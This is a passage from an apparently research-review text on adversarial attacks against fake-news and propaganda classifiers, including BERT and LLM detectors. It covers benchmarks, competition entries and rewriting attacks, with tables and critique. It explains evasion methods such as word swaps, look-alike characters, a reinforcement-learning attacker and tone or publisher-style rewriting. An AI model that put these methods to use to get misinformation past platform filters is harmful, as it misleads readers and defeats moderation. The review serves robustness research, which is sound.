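| SCPN | 0.00; 82%; 12 | 0.11; 54%; 12 | 0.07; 66%; 12 | 0.01; 41%; 11 |

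BERT-ATTACK scores highest on three tasks. The genetic attack narrowly beats it on propaganda, but uses more than ten times as many queries. BAE also gets its replacements from BERT, yet it scored only 0.14 on propaganda, so implementation details matter a lot. The long texts take several hundred to a few thousand queries each, and the short ones mostly take between 50 and 250. Some later tests impose a limit of 50, under which most of these attacks would often run out of queries even on a single sentence.

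On news articles, SCPN changed more predictions than TextFooler did, with about 12 queries instead of 793. Its score is zero because its outputs had almost nothing in common with the originals, with a character similarity of 0.02. Przybyła and colleagues attribute SCPN's poor scores to a paraphraser offering fewer candidates than an attack that makes local edits, but this doesn't fit the table very well. SCPN's designers built it to paraphrase single sentences, so it probably returned something very short in place of a whole article. We can learn little from this result about paraphrase attacks that can handle long texts.

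Rumour threads were the hardest to attack. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread carries some sign of whether the story is credible, so the attacker has to change many posts. They also warn that BLEURT may be unreliable on tweets, which could make these scores too low.

### Whether larger models are safer

The next table gives the best attack's score against each victim classifier, first for untargeted attacks and then for targeted ones. The targeted tests use only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly flagged.

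| Victim | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiLSTM | 0.64; 0.61 | 0.54; 0.66 | 0.61; 0.59 | 0.32; 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.60; 0.57 | 0.50; 0.50 | 0.53; 0.41 | 0.20; 0.39 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.55; 0.57 | 0.50; 0.55 | 0.57; 0.50 | 0.30; 0.41 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.45; 0.31 | 0.44; 0.53 | 0.58; 0.52 | 0.21; 0.44 |

In the targeted tests, BERT was the most robust model on every task except hyperpartisan news. On fact checking, the best attack on Gemma 7B scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer and more accurate models are no less vulnerable, and that a smaller model may be the better choice where people will try to evade it.

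The first half of that conclusion is well supported, the second less so. Apart from fact checking, the gaps in BERT's favour are small (0.50 against 0.53 for propaganda). Gemma 7B was by far the hardest victim to attack on news articles and had the lowest untargeted score on propaganda. Each victim's targeted test contains only the texts that victim caught, so the four were tested on somewhat different texts. These tests were also small. If the 416 sentences attacked in the propaganda task have the same mix as the dataset, only about 120 contain propaganda.

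In the full results, the effect of model size also depends heavily on the kind of edit. On fact checking, DeepWordBug's misspellings changed 58% of the BiLSTM's predictions and 53% of BERT's, but only 9% of Gemma 2B's and 6% of Gemma 7B's. BERT-ATTACK, which swaps words, changed 86%, 77%, 83% and 85% respectively. The larger models were far more robust to misspellings but no more robust to swapped words, perhaps because their much larger training data contained many more misspellings.

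### What targeting changes

Jin and colleagues found it much harder to get a fake article classified as real than the reverse. BODEGA's results agree for fact checking, where targeted attacks scored lower against all four victims, and for hyperpartisan news, where they scored lower against all except Gemma 2B. For rumours, however, targeted attacks scored higher against every victim, and BERT-ATTACK changed almost all the predictions on rumours that Gemma 7B had caught. Targeted attacks also scored higher for propaganda against three of the victims, with no difference for BERT.

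The balance of the datasets might explain this pattern, though Przybyła and colleagues don't offer an explanation. About half of the news articles and claims are non-credible, compared with about a third of the rumour threads and propaganda sentences. A classifier trained mostly on credible texts tends to label a text credible unless it contains signs of misinformation. An attacker then only has to remove those signs to get a rumour labelled credible, but has to add them to get a credible thread labelled a rumour. If this explanation is right, filters on real platforms could be easier to evade than the untargeted scores suggest, because platforms presumably receive far more ordinary posts than misinformation.

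### Reading the best examples by hand

Przybyła and colleagues also examined the 20 highest-scoring examples in each task from BERT-ATTACK's attack on the BiLSTM. They judged that 66 of the 80 (82.5%) would keep their original label. Of the other 14, which had changed too much, eight were in rumours, five in fact checking, one in hyperpartisan news and none in propaganda.

The propaganda edits were often real synonyms, such as "houses" for "homes" in a sentence about hurricane damage. In news articles, the attack usually changed a detail that the rest of the article didn't depend on. This is harder to do with tweets, because the replies in a thread rarely repeat the original story.

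The fact-checking examples include the best and worst in the collection. In one, the attack replaced a comma with a question mark in the evidence about the film director Sabbir Khan, and the BiLSTM changed its verdict on the claim that he had directed a movie. This is a clear error by the classifier. In another, the attack took the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986 and changed the year to 1987, while the evidence still gave 1986. The new claim is false, so a classifier that had accepted the original would be right to reject this one. The edit still got one of the 20 best scores in its task because it changed only one digit.

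These examples had the highest scores against the weakest victim, so the share of ordinary successful attacks that keep their label is probably lower than 82.5%. The judgements also depend on what the label means. In a hyperpartisan article about the war in Syria, BERT-ATTACK changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo", and Przybyła and colleagues counted this as harmless. That is right if the label describes the website's bias, but for a fact-checker the edit introduces a new false claim.

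### InCrediblAE and its two rankings

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes InCrediblAE, a competition based on BODEGA and held as part of the CheckThat! lab on misinformation detection. Six teams attacked three classifiers on BODEGA's four tasks and a fifth, identifying tweets that support false claims about COVID-19. Two of the classifiers were the BiLSTM and BERT. The third was a RoBERTa model that the organisers had trained partly on BERT-ATTACK's successful examples and revealed a week before the deadline.

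The organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score over all 15 combinations of task and victim. For each team, they also had people judge whether 100 successful attacks on the RoBERTa fact-checking model preserved the meaning of the text. The last column below estimates how often an attack both fooled the classifier and kept the meaning. It multiplies the share of examples judged to keep the meaning by the share of predictions the team changed in the same test.

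| Team | Main method | Average BODEGA score | Examples that kept their meaning | Fooled the classifier and kept the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFact | Several word substitution attacks, each used if the last one fails | 0.75 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Word substitution with beam search | 0.71 | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Genetic search over look-alike characters and split words | 0.49 | 62% | 62% |
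| Palöri | Word substitution with a masked language model | 0.48 | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters and word substitution | 0.38 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.35 | 99% | 50% |

For comparison, BERT-ATTACK averaged 0.43 and DeepWordBug 0.27. The top two teams in the automatic ranking are at the bottom of the human one, along with Palöri. This is partly because the two rankings cover different tests, but the gap remains for fact checking alone. In that test, TextTrojaners' examples had an average semantic score of 0.84 and MMU_NLP's had 0.78, but people accepted only 7% of TextTrojaners' examples and 96% of MMU_NLP's.

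Przybyła and colleagues attribute much of this to changed names, places and dates, which matter a lot in a factual claim. The judges were told to count such changes as changes of meaning. But a claim can change meaning and keep its label, since a false claim about 1990 may be just as false about 1991. More than 7% of TextTrojaners' examples may therefore have kept their label, though nobody measured this. The first two judges of each example agreed only moderately (0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Fact checking is also the worst case for word substitution. The same teams might have done much better on propaganda, where none of BODEGA's 20 best examples lost its label.

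The judges' preference for look-alike characters also calls for some caution. Replacing an "o" with a zero doesn't change what a claim means, but a reader may find the text odd and stop trusting it, an effect neither ranking measures. A filter could also convert these characters back to ordinary letters before classifying the text.

The specially trained RoBERTa was harder to attack than ordinary BERT, but only on some tasks. On propaganda, BERT-ATTACK scored 0.43 against BERT and 0.20 against RoBERTa. Palöri's and TurQUaz's scores fell even more, while OpenFact's fell only from 0.68 to 0.62. On fact checking, most attacks did about as well against either model, though SINAI's score fell from 0.82 to 0.44. BERT and RoBERTa are different models, so the training may not be the only reason for these differences.

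### BeamAttack

TextTrojaners' entry shows how an attack can do so well on one ranking and so badly on the other. Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter (2024) describe it in *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024* under the name BeamAttack. BERT-ATTACK is greedy, whereas BeamAttack keeps many partly altered versions of the text going at once:

1. It ranks the words by importance, either as BERT-ATTACK does or with LIME, a tool that estimates each word's influence by testing many randomly altered copies of the text.
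2. It takes the words in that order. For each one, RoBERTa suggests the $b$ most likely replacements. BeamAttack can also leave the word alone or delete it.
3. It submits the resulting versions to the victim and keeps the $k$ that do most to lower the score for the original class. Each further word therefore takes about $k \times b$ queries.
4. It continues until at least $h$ versions (usually 10) have changed the prediction, and returns the one that BLEURT rates as most similar to the original.

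BODEGA's semantic score also comes from BLEURT, so BeamAttack's last step picks the version that will get the highest semantic score. If BLEURT overrates some kinds of edit, that step will favour them. RoBERTa's suggestions don't correct this bias, because the attack chooses them to fit the context rather than to match the original word. For example, "1987" fits a sentence about a film as well as "1986" does. The organisers also found that deleting words sometimes left nonsense.

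BeamAttack's search takes many queries. Against BERT on hyperpartisan news, it used 4,328 queries per article, compared with 648 for BERT-ATTACK. Against the RoBERTa model, it needed 15,458 per rumour thread. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried different values of $k$ on 30 propaganda sentences, the scores kept rising up to $k = 100$, which took 16,500 queries per sentence, but they settled for $k = 60$.

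Some of BeamAttack's lead over BERT-ATTACK may not come from better edits. Against the BiLSTM on hyperpartisan news, both attacks changed nearly every prediction while changing only about 1% of the characters, yet BeamAttack's semantic score was 0.91 and BERT-ATTACK's was 0.66. In an article of 20 sentences and 2,500 characters, 1% is 25 characters, or roughly five words. Even if those words were in five different sentences and each of those sentences scored 0 on BLEURT, the average would be 0.75, so something else must be lowering BERT-ATTACK's score. One possible cause is that older attack programs change capital letters and spacing, although BODEGA is meant to ignore these changes.

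### XARELLO

All the attacks described so far start from scratch with every text, but someone who spreads misinformation for a living would remember what worked last time. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) tests an attack that learns from earlier attempts. The attack, called XARELLO, uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding actions that lead to good results.

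XARELLO first practises on up to 3,200 texts that are not part of the final test. An action consists of choosing one position in the text and one of 20 replacements that BERT suggests for it. If the prediction changes, the reward is 1. Otherwise it depends on how far the swap moved the victim's score. Write $s(x_t)$ for the non-credible score after step $t$, and $f(x)$ for the victim's original label, which is 1 for non-credible and 0 for credible. The reward is

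$$r_t = \big(s(x_t) - s(x_{t-1})\big)\big(1 - 2f(x)\big).$$

The second factor sets the sign of the reward. When the victim has flagged a text, the factor is −1, so a swap that lowers the score gets a positive reward. In the invented example, replacing "shocking" with "startling" lowered the fake score from 0.90 to 0.62, for a reward of 0.28. XARELLO uses many such rewards to train a network to predict which swaps will lead to rewards in a new text. It then stops learning and attacks the test texts, trying short sequences of swaps before longer ones.

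The table gives the untargeted scores against BERT and the average number of queries. The middle column is for XARELLO without the practice.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO, no practice | XARELLO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propaganda | 0.429; 80 | 0.360; 90 | 0.512; 30 |
| Fact checking | 0.535; 147 | 0.559; 74 | 0.773; 7 |
| Rumours | 0.181; 774 | 0.145; 764 | 0.227; 632 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.601; 648 | 0.340; 600 | 0.341; 564 |

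Practice clearly helped on the short texts. It made almost no difference on news articles, probably because XARELLO can make only five changes at a time while practising, which is seldom enough to change the classifier's decision on a long article. Gemma 2B was again no safer than BERT: the attack's average score over the four tasks was 0.578 against Gemma 2B and 0.463 against BERT.

The count of seven queries per claim, which would be hard for a platform to notice, evidently leaves out the queries XARELLO makes while practicing. XARELLO goes through the practice texts 20 times, making 5 to 25 attempts per text each time. For fact checking, that adds up to between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries before the first real attack. XARELLO then uses about 140 fewer queries per claim than BERT-ATTACK, so its total would be lower only after somewhere between 2,300 and 11,500 claims, and only if the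 platform didn't update its classifier in the meantime.

Przybyła and colleagues then studied 67 propaganda sentences that BERT no longer detected after XARELLO edited them. Many of the edits replaced only part of a word. "Hypocritically" became "hypoclipically", which a hurried reader might not notice, and "vocations" became "vassations", which isn't a word but looks like one. XARELLO had also learned to replace emotional wording with bland wording, such as "work" for "that type of injustice". About half of these replacements were ungrammatical. Some of the rest may have changed the correct label, as removing "heartless" did in the sentence about the mayor.

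## Edits that change the facts and keep the style

The edit that changed the year of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987 was a bad adversarial example, because it made a true claim false. In a second kind of test, the tester makes edits like this on purpose, changing what a text claims so that the correct label changes too, while keeping the style the same. The classifier fails if its prediction doesn't change.

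Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call the two kinds of failure "fickle" and "obstinate". A fickle example is an ordinary adversarial example. An obstinate example reverses both of its conditions:

$$f(x^*) = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad y(x^*) \neq y(x).$$

If the classifier was right about $x$, it must be wrong about $x^*$. In one example, BERT had to decide whether two questions about analog and digital systems were duplicates. Both asked for the difference between the systems, and BERT called them duplicates with 92.2% confidence. After an edit changed "difference" to "sameness" in one question, BERT still called them duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

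A classifier that labels every text "real" always passes the usual test, because its answer never changes, and always fails this one for the same reason. The two tests are easy to confuse. *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?* describes adversarial examples as a test of whether a network keeps giving the same output, but its list of examples includes distorted facts, for which the same output is a mistake.

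Training a classifier to withstand synonym swaps can make it more likely to miss edits that change the meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans used random synonym swaps in training BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36.6% to 10.6%, but the success rate of antonym swaps, which should have changed the answer, rose from 57.5% to 63.3%. The training had taught BERT to ignore small changes, including antonym swaps. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since a different kind of adversarial training cut the success rate of synonym attacks to 21.7% and left the antonym rate about the same.

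### Swapping Walmart for Apple

In *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019) tried the second test on Fakebox, an existing detector that checks whether an article is written like real news. Fakebox labels an article "impartial", "biased" or "unsure" and gives higher scores to text that looks more reliable.

Fakebox did badly in a first test on 6,335 unaltered articles, about half of them fake. Its accuracy was 62.4% even with the "unsure" cases excluded, and it labelled more of the real articles biased (1,477) than impartial (1,159).

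They then took real articles that Fakebox had labelled impartial and altered them by hand in three ways:

| Edit | Example | Fakebox's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact distortion (changing people, places, times or amounts) | "Walmart" becomes "Apple" throughout an article about the Republican Party and Walmart | Falls by 0.0073 |
| Subject-object exchange | The police shooting a gangster becomes a gangster shooting a policeman | Doesn't change |
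| Cause confounding (linking unrelated events, or cutting out part of a story) | An article about Walmart (0.7151) mixed with one about Cleveland politics (0.7652) | Rises to 0.8585 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the second result to word counts, which stay the same when subject and object are swapped. If Fakebox ignores word order, no amount of training data would teach it who shot whom. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (2018) had already built 971 sentence pairs by swapping subject and object, to test models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

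Zhou and colleagues report only a handful of scores and don't say what share of altered articles got past Fakebox, so their result is more a demonstration than a measurement. The third example is weaker than the other two, because mixing two accurate articles produces a confused text but not necessarily a false claim. "Impartial" is arguably still the right label for the Apple article, which is no more slanted than the Walmart one, and the mistake is to treat that label as if it meant "true".

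Fakebox also made errors on unaltered articles. The real articles it rejected often contained words like "terror", "prison" and "Trump", or looked like the work of amateurs. So Fakebox could accept a false story if it is carefully written, and might reject a true eyewitness account because the style is clumsy.

### Negations, names and adverbs

Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, ran a more systematic version with three automatic or partly automatic edits, and stated in advance how an ideal detector should respond to each:

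1. **Negation** tests compositional meaning, or how words combine into a claim. A script adds or removes "not" after verbs such as "is" and "should". The label should flip.
2. **Party reversal** tests knowledge of how names relate to parties. It replaces a Democrat with a random Republican, or the reverse, in true statements that the new name makes false. For example, Elizabeth Warren replaces Donald Trump as the person threatening to cut Berkeley's federal funds. The label should change to fake.
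3. **Adverb removal** tests sensitivity to modifiers. It deletes words such as "totally" and "absolutely" from fake statements. The label should stay the same.

The attacks targeted two BERT classifiers. One was trained on LIAR, a set of short statements by politicians, with its six truth ratings merged into real and fake. The other was trained on news articles from a Kaggle dataset, apparently the one Jin and colleagues used for TextFooler.

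| | LIAR classifier | Kaggle classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on unaltered text | 57.5% | 98.8% |
| Labels flipped by negation (should flip) | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Labels flipped by party reversal (should flip) | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Labels flipped by adverb removal (should not flip) | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The Kaggle classifier labels almost every article correctly, and its labels stay the same when a script negates the articles' sentences. Its accuracy must come from something other than what the articles assert.

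Flores and Hao expected negation to reverse every label, which is too strict. If a fake article contains one false claim and twenty true ones, negating all of them leaves twenty false claims, and "fake" is still correct. The script also misses many sentences, but 0.3% would not be a good result even after any reasonable correction for these problems.

The LIAR classifier looks better, and Flores and Hao suggest that LIAR's more factual statements helped it learn. But its result is weak evidence of understanding, because its 57.5% accuracy was close to chance, and a classifier with low confidence in most of its predictions can change them for almost any reason.

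Passing the adverb test may not mean much either. Flores and Hao point out that both classifiers' predictions stayed the same in the vast majority of cases, so the classifiers may not respond to edits like these. They can't be unresponsive to all small edits, though, if BERT-ATTACK could mislead a similar classifier by changing about ten words per article. They just don't seem to rely on the word "not".

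Flores and Hao also estimated how much each word pushed the Kaggle classifier towards "fake". Names that appear only once or twice in the dataset, such as "Gore" and "Marco", were among the words with the most extreme scores, while "Trump", "Hillary" and "Obama" averaged close to zero. Flores and Hao argue that all sorts of publications mention the famous names, so only the rare ones can point to a particular kind of source.

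### When the same model writes the truth and the lie

The detectors discussed so far had never been trained on altered facts. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained theirs on such examples in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They argue that detection by style works on human writing because people write differently when they lie, whereas a language model writes the same way whether or not its output is true.

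Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. If $s$ is the style of a text, then

$$\frac{P(\text{false} \mid s)}{P(\text{true} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{false})}{P(s \mid \text{true})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}.$$

If false and true texts have the same mix of styles, the first fraction on the right is 1, and a text's style is no evidence of whether it is true.

The experiments used Grover, a language model for news that comes with a detector. In the first, Grover answered questions in text added to the end of CNN articles, and people marked each answer true or false. After training on such examples, the detector distinguished true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Part of that accuracy came from length, because false answers tended to be longer. Accuracy was 62% on short false answers.

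The second experiment altered *New York Times* articles by removing some negations and adding the same number elsewhere, at points where a language model rated them plausible. The detector's accuracy at telling altered articles from originals was 53% with two edits per article and 65% with either six or ten.

The same kind of detector reached 95% at detecting a single machine-written sentence at the end of a human-written article. So it could pick out one odd sentence in a long text, but it couldn't distinguish true sentences from false ones. Grover and GPT-2 are old, but the argument doesn't depend on their quality, and it matters more now that honest writers also use language models.

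People found the first task hard too. A volunteer with only the text got an F1 score of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71, and another who could look things up got 0.84. Each condition had only one person, but the result makes sense, because neither a classifier nor a person who has never heard of an event can tell from the article alone that a name in it is wrong.

### The look of an unreliable source

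If a detector's output changes with tone but not with altered facts, the detector has probably learned what unreliable sources look like. Either test alone leaves room for other explanations. A detector that checks facts could still make fickle errors on oddly worded text, and one that hardly responds to any edit could make obstinate errors.

Such a detector can still be useful for deciding what people should check first. Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, studied 1,627 articles that journalists had fact-checked. Classifying by style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but separated fake from real ones poorly (0.46). The researchers still recommend the hyperpartisan classifier for pre-screening.

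By their count, the hyperpartisan publishers produced 801 of the articles, including 291 of the 299 that were at least partly false. A classifier that perfectly identified these publishers would therefore halve the number of articles to review and keep 97% of the fakes. About 36% of the articles reviewed would be fake, compared with 18% if reviewers picked at random. But 458 of the 801 were mostly true, and using the same classifier to remove articles automatically would take those down too. Srba and colleagues likewise see credibility signals as a way to support human experts, not replace them.

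The real classifier sorts articles less accurately than this, and the benefit depends on forgers not adapting. If a forger changed one name in a mainstream article, the altered version would be sorted with the articles that nobody checks.

### Detectors built on large language models

A large language model knows far more about the world than a BERT classifier trained on one dataset, so it has a better chance of noticing an altered fact. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested this with 6,798 fake articles written by language models, many of them based on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. The table gives the share that each detector labelled fake, as a range over two sets of articles that went through different rounds of polishing:

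| Detector | Invented from a topic alone | Small changes to a true claim | True claim in the wrong context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10–12% | 1–2% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 71–73% | 41–49% | 46–50% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 64–67% | 46–52% | 43–47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 79–82% | 49–55% | 56–58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium thinking | 90–92% | 61–66% | 63–66% |

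The newer models did much better than GPT-4o, but all of them missed far more of the small changes than of the complete inventions. Reasoning helped Gemini 3 Flash but made GPT-5.1 worse in two of these three columns, although Wang and colleagues write that it improves accuracy.

The dataset contains no real articles, so it can't show how often a detector labels true news fake. Some of the improvement over GPT-4o could come from newer models labeling articles fake more readily. The comparison between columns is safer because it holds the detector fixed. But the articles are not edited versions of one another, so the experiment doesn't directly measure whether a detector changes its label when a fact changes.

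Detectors that compare a post's text with its image face a similar problem. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* that a false post's text and image may conflict in only a few details, such as a misidentified person, and that a detector can miss these among the many details that agree. Their detector, built on a language model that also processes images, first picks out the parts of the post that matter most to the decision, then keeps evidence of agreement separate from evidence of conflict. It outperformed the methods they compared it with on three standard datasets, but those scores don't show whether it would change its answer if someone altered one fact in a post.

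Style still affects these models. Singh (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, found that three smaller models became far less accurate when a rewrite changed the style but not the facts. But the effect isn't always in the expected direction. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), rewriting 50 real entertainment stories as hard news raised the number that GPT-5.2 labeled fake from 11 to 16, so something other than a gossipy tone must have led to those labels.

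## Rewriting whole articles with a language model

A language model can rewrite a whole news article in another tone or another publisher's style within seconds. The rewrite changes nearly every sentence but is supposed to keep the article's claims, and therefore its label.

Wu and colleagues designed the test that later work builds on. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the test articles in PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN, giving fake news the style of CNN and real news the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. They compared how well 13 detectors did on the original and rewritten articles. The attack rewrites each article once and never queries the detector, so a platform couldn't detect the attack by looking for repeated submissions.

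One LUN article claimed that cannabis oil can treat cancer. A detector built on RoBERTa labelled the original as fake but two restyled versions as real.

The table gives each detector's F1 score before and after the attack, rounded to one decimal place. The first ten detectors were trained on each dataset. The last three are general-purpose models that received only a question.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
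| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dEFEND (recurrent network) | 82.6 to 70.4 | 70.7 to 66.4 | 80.9 to 61.8 |
| SAFE (convolutional network) | 79.9 to 71.1 | 70.6 to 67.7 | 79.5 to 66.3 |
| SentGCN (network linking sentences) | 80.8 to 67.0 | 69.3 to 63.7 | 79.7 to 63.0 |
| DualEmo (BERT with emotion features) | 87.8 to 72.4 | 75.4 to 69.5 | 81.5 to 56.6 |
| BERT | 85.0 to 72.3 | 74.5 to 69.0 | 81.0 to 56.4 |
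| RoBERTa | 87.4 to 76.2 | 74.1 to 71.0 | 82.1 to 52.5 |
| DeBERTa | 86.3 to 74.6 | 73.8 to 71.0 | 83.7 to 53.3 |
| UDA (BERT with back-translated copies) | 87.7 to 77.6 | 74.2 to 69.7 | 82.9 to 62.2 |
| PET (trained to fill in a blank) | 85.5 to 74.5 | 74.6 to 71.6 | 83.7 to 52.6 |
| KPT (like PET, with more label words) | 87.7 to 74.4 | 74.2 to 71.6 | 84.1 to 52.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 to 42.1 | 56.3 to 39.6 | 80.0 to 59.6 |
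| InstructGPT | 64.6 to 43.9 | 50.4 to 41.3 | 68.2 to 56.8 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 63.2 to 33.2 | 53.5 to 25.8 | 71.0 to 32.6 |

Wu and colleagues' headline figure, a loss of up to 38 points, comes from LLaMA2-13B on LUN and isn't typical. RoBERTa lost 29.65 points on LUN but only 3.05 on GossipCop, where none of the ten trained detectors lost more than 6.

After the attack, LLaMA2-13B did worse than guessing, with F1 scores of 33.2, 25.8 and 32.6 on the three datasets. These test sets contain equal numbers of real and fake articles, so a detector that gave every article the same label would have an F1 of 33.3. A score below that means the detector mislabeled more than half of the articles.

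Giving GPT-3.5 four labelled examples raised its score under attack by less than 2 points on each dataset. Training LLaMA2-13B on the original articles raised its GossipCop score from 25.8 to 47.8, but its LUN score only from 32.6 to 34.3.

### The part played by the tabloid

Wu and colleagues also ran the attack with *The Sun*, a British tabloid, in place of the *National Enquirer*, and with *The New York Times* in place of CNN. These are the F1 scores on LUN:

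| Real news rewritten as | Fake news rewritten as | RoBERTa | LLaMA2-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *National Enquirer* | CNN | 52.47 | 32.64 |
| *National Enquirer* | *The New York Times* | 53.62 | 33.00 |
| *The Sun* | CNN | 68.31 | 50.81 |
| *The Sun* | *The New York Times* | 69.46 | 51.33 |

Changing the respectable publisher makes almost no difference. With a different tabloid, RoBERTa recovers nearly 16 of the 30 points it lost, and LLaMA2-13B recovers 18 of its 38, although the fake articles are the same. So about half of the loss on LUN depends on rewriting real news as *National Enquirer* stories, which someone spreading fake news has no reason to do. The paper attributes the losses to camouflaged fake news, but it doesn't give separate results for real and fake articles. A test that rewrote only the fake articles would measure the threat better.

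### Why the datasets differ

Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the large losses on LUN. Its fake articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, which all have distinctive styles, and its test articles come from publishers that don't appear in the training data.

The point about publishers probably explains less, because a detector that had memorised particular publishers' habits would already do badly on unaltered articles from new ones. A detector that loses 30 points under attack must have learned a difference in style that carries over to new publishers. In LUN, the obvious difference is newswire style, because all the trusted articles come from a newswire archive. A detector can learn to treat dry agency prose as a sign of real news, and rewriting a wire story in the style of the *National Enquirer* removes that sign.

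The GossipCop result is harder to explain, because a detector that relied on E! Online's house style should lose far more than 3 points when a rewrite removes that style. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-13B lost 17 and 28 points on the same texts, so the rewriting did change the articles in ways that affect other models. The trained detectors probably relied on something the rewriting preserved, such as which celebrities a story mentions or what kind of event it reports.

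### Whether restyled articles keep their claims

Wu and colleagues didn't report checking whether the articles rewritten for the attack kept their original claims. They checked a related set of rewrites, made for training in an objective tone. GPT-3.5 summarised the main claim of one version and labelled whether the other version supported it. It labelled the claim as supported in 86% to 89% of the pairs from GossipCop and LUN, but it had also written the rewrites.

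A check like this can miss small changes. One article said photos showed Malia Obama smoking marijuana at a concert, and its objective rewrite says she was "allegedly" doing so. The rewrite reports the claim instead of asserting it, and a fact-checker might rate the two versions differently.

The tabloid versions are more worrying. A rewrite in a sober style can leave out the drama, but a *National Enquirer* version of a dull wire story has to add it, and GPT-3.5 may have invented details to do so. If it did, some of the "real" articles in the attack contained false claims, and a detector was right to call them fake.

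### Changing the tone

In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) changed the emotional tone of articles instead of imitating a publisher. They prompted a language model, apparently LLaMA-3.1-8B, to rewrite each article to sound positive, negative or neutral without changing its facts or length. They used Wu and colleagues' test articles for PolitiFact and GossipCop.

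Earlier research had linked fake news with negative sentiment and true news with positive sentiment. Their first attack therefore made the real articles negative and the fake ones positive:

| Detector | PolitiFact, F1 before and after | GossipCop, F1 before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa (trained on each dataset) | 81.33 and 59.82 | 74.05 and 57.96 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (no training) | 72.66 and 67.74 | 54.38 and 50.41 |
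| Qwen2.5-7B (no training) | 58.40 and 53.25 | 46.82 and 41.35 |

RoBERTa's drop of 21.5 points on PolitiFact amounts to roughly 20 of the 90 test articles. Its starting score is also 6 points lower than in Wu and colleagues' test, which should have used the same articles, so small differences on this dataset don't mean much.

The GossipCop result is more surprising, because RoBERTa lost 16 points there, compared with 3 under the publisher attack, so it wasn't robust to every kind of rewriting. Perhaps it had learned that fake celebrity stories tend to be about feuds and break-ups, while E! Online is more cheerful. Reversing the sentiment would hide that difference, but a tabloid style might not.

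### What the flip counts show

Tahmasebi and colleagues then rewrote all the articles in one tone at a time and tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on each version. For every article they recorded the correct label and the model's predictions on the original and the rewrite.

LLaMA-3.1-8B caught 267 of the 792 fakes among the original GossipCop articles. It missed 128 of those 267 after neutral rewriting, but only 26 after positive and 34 after negative rewriting. Errors on real articles followed the opposite pattern. Of the 633 real articles it had labelled correctly, it labelled 81 as fake after neutral rewriting, 260 after positive and 299 after negative. Results on PolitiFact were similar, though the counts were smaller. After neutral rewriting, the model missed 10 of the 22 fakes it had caught.

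Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to treat neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake, and that neutral rewriting is the hardest for them to handle. Adding up the flips in both directions gives a fuller picture for GossipCop:

| Version | Real articles labelled real (of 792) | Fake articles labelled fake (of 792) | All correct answers (of 1,584) | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
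| Original | 633 | 267 | 900 | 54.38 |
| Positive | 391 | 438 | 829 | 52.29 |
| Negative | 361 | 505 | 866 | 54.29 |
| Neutral | 630 | 201 | 831 | 48.70 |

The detector gets almost the same number of articles right after neutral and positive rewriting. Neutral rewriting gives a lower F1 because the detector labels 77% of the articles real, and its poor result on fakes lowers the average of the two classes' F1 scores. After an emotional rewrite, LLaMA-3.1-8B catches more fakes than before, but it also labels hundreds of real stories fake. Of the three kinds of rewriting, only the neutral one would help someone spread fake news.

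This pattern may be specific to models that were not trained on the task. After neutral rewriting, a DeBERTa detector trained on GossipCop recognised 87% of the fakes but only 55% of the real articles, so it mostly erred by labelling real articles as fake. Neutral prose may look unlike the E! Online articles that GossipCop uses as real news, which would make it a sign of fake news in that dataset.

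### Thirty articles checked by hand

An expert on misinformation compared 30 rewritten PolitiFact articles with the originals, ten for each tone, and marked any that had changed a fact. All ten neutral versions passed. The negative versions did worst, with seven out of ten passing, and most of the failures were due to altered quotations.

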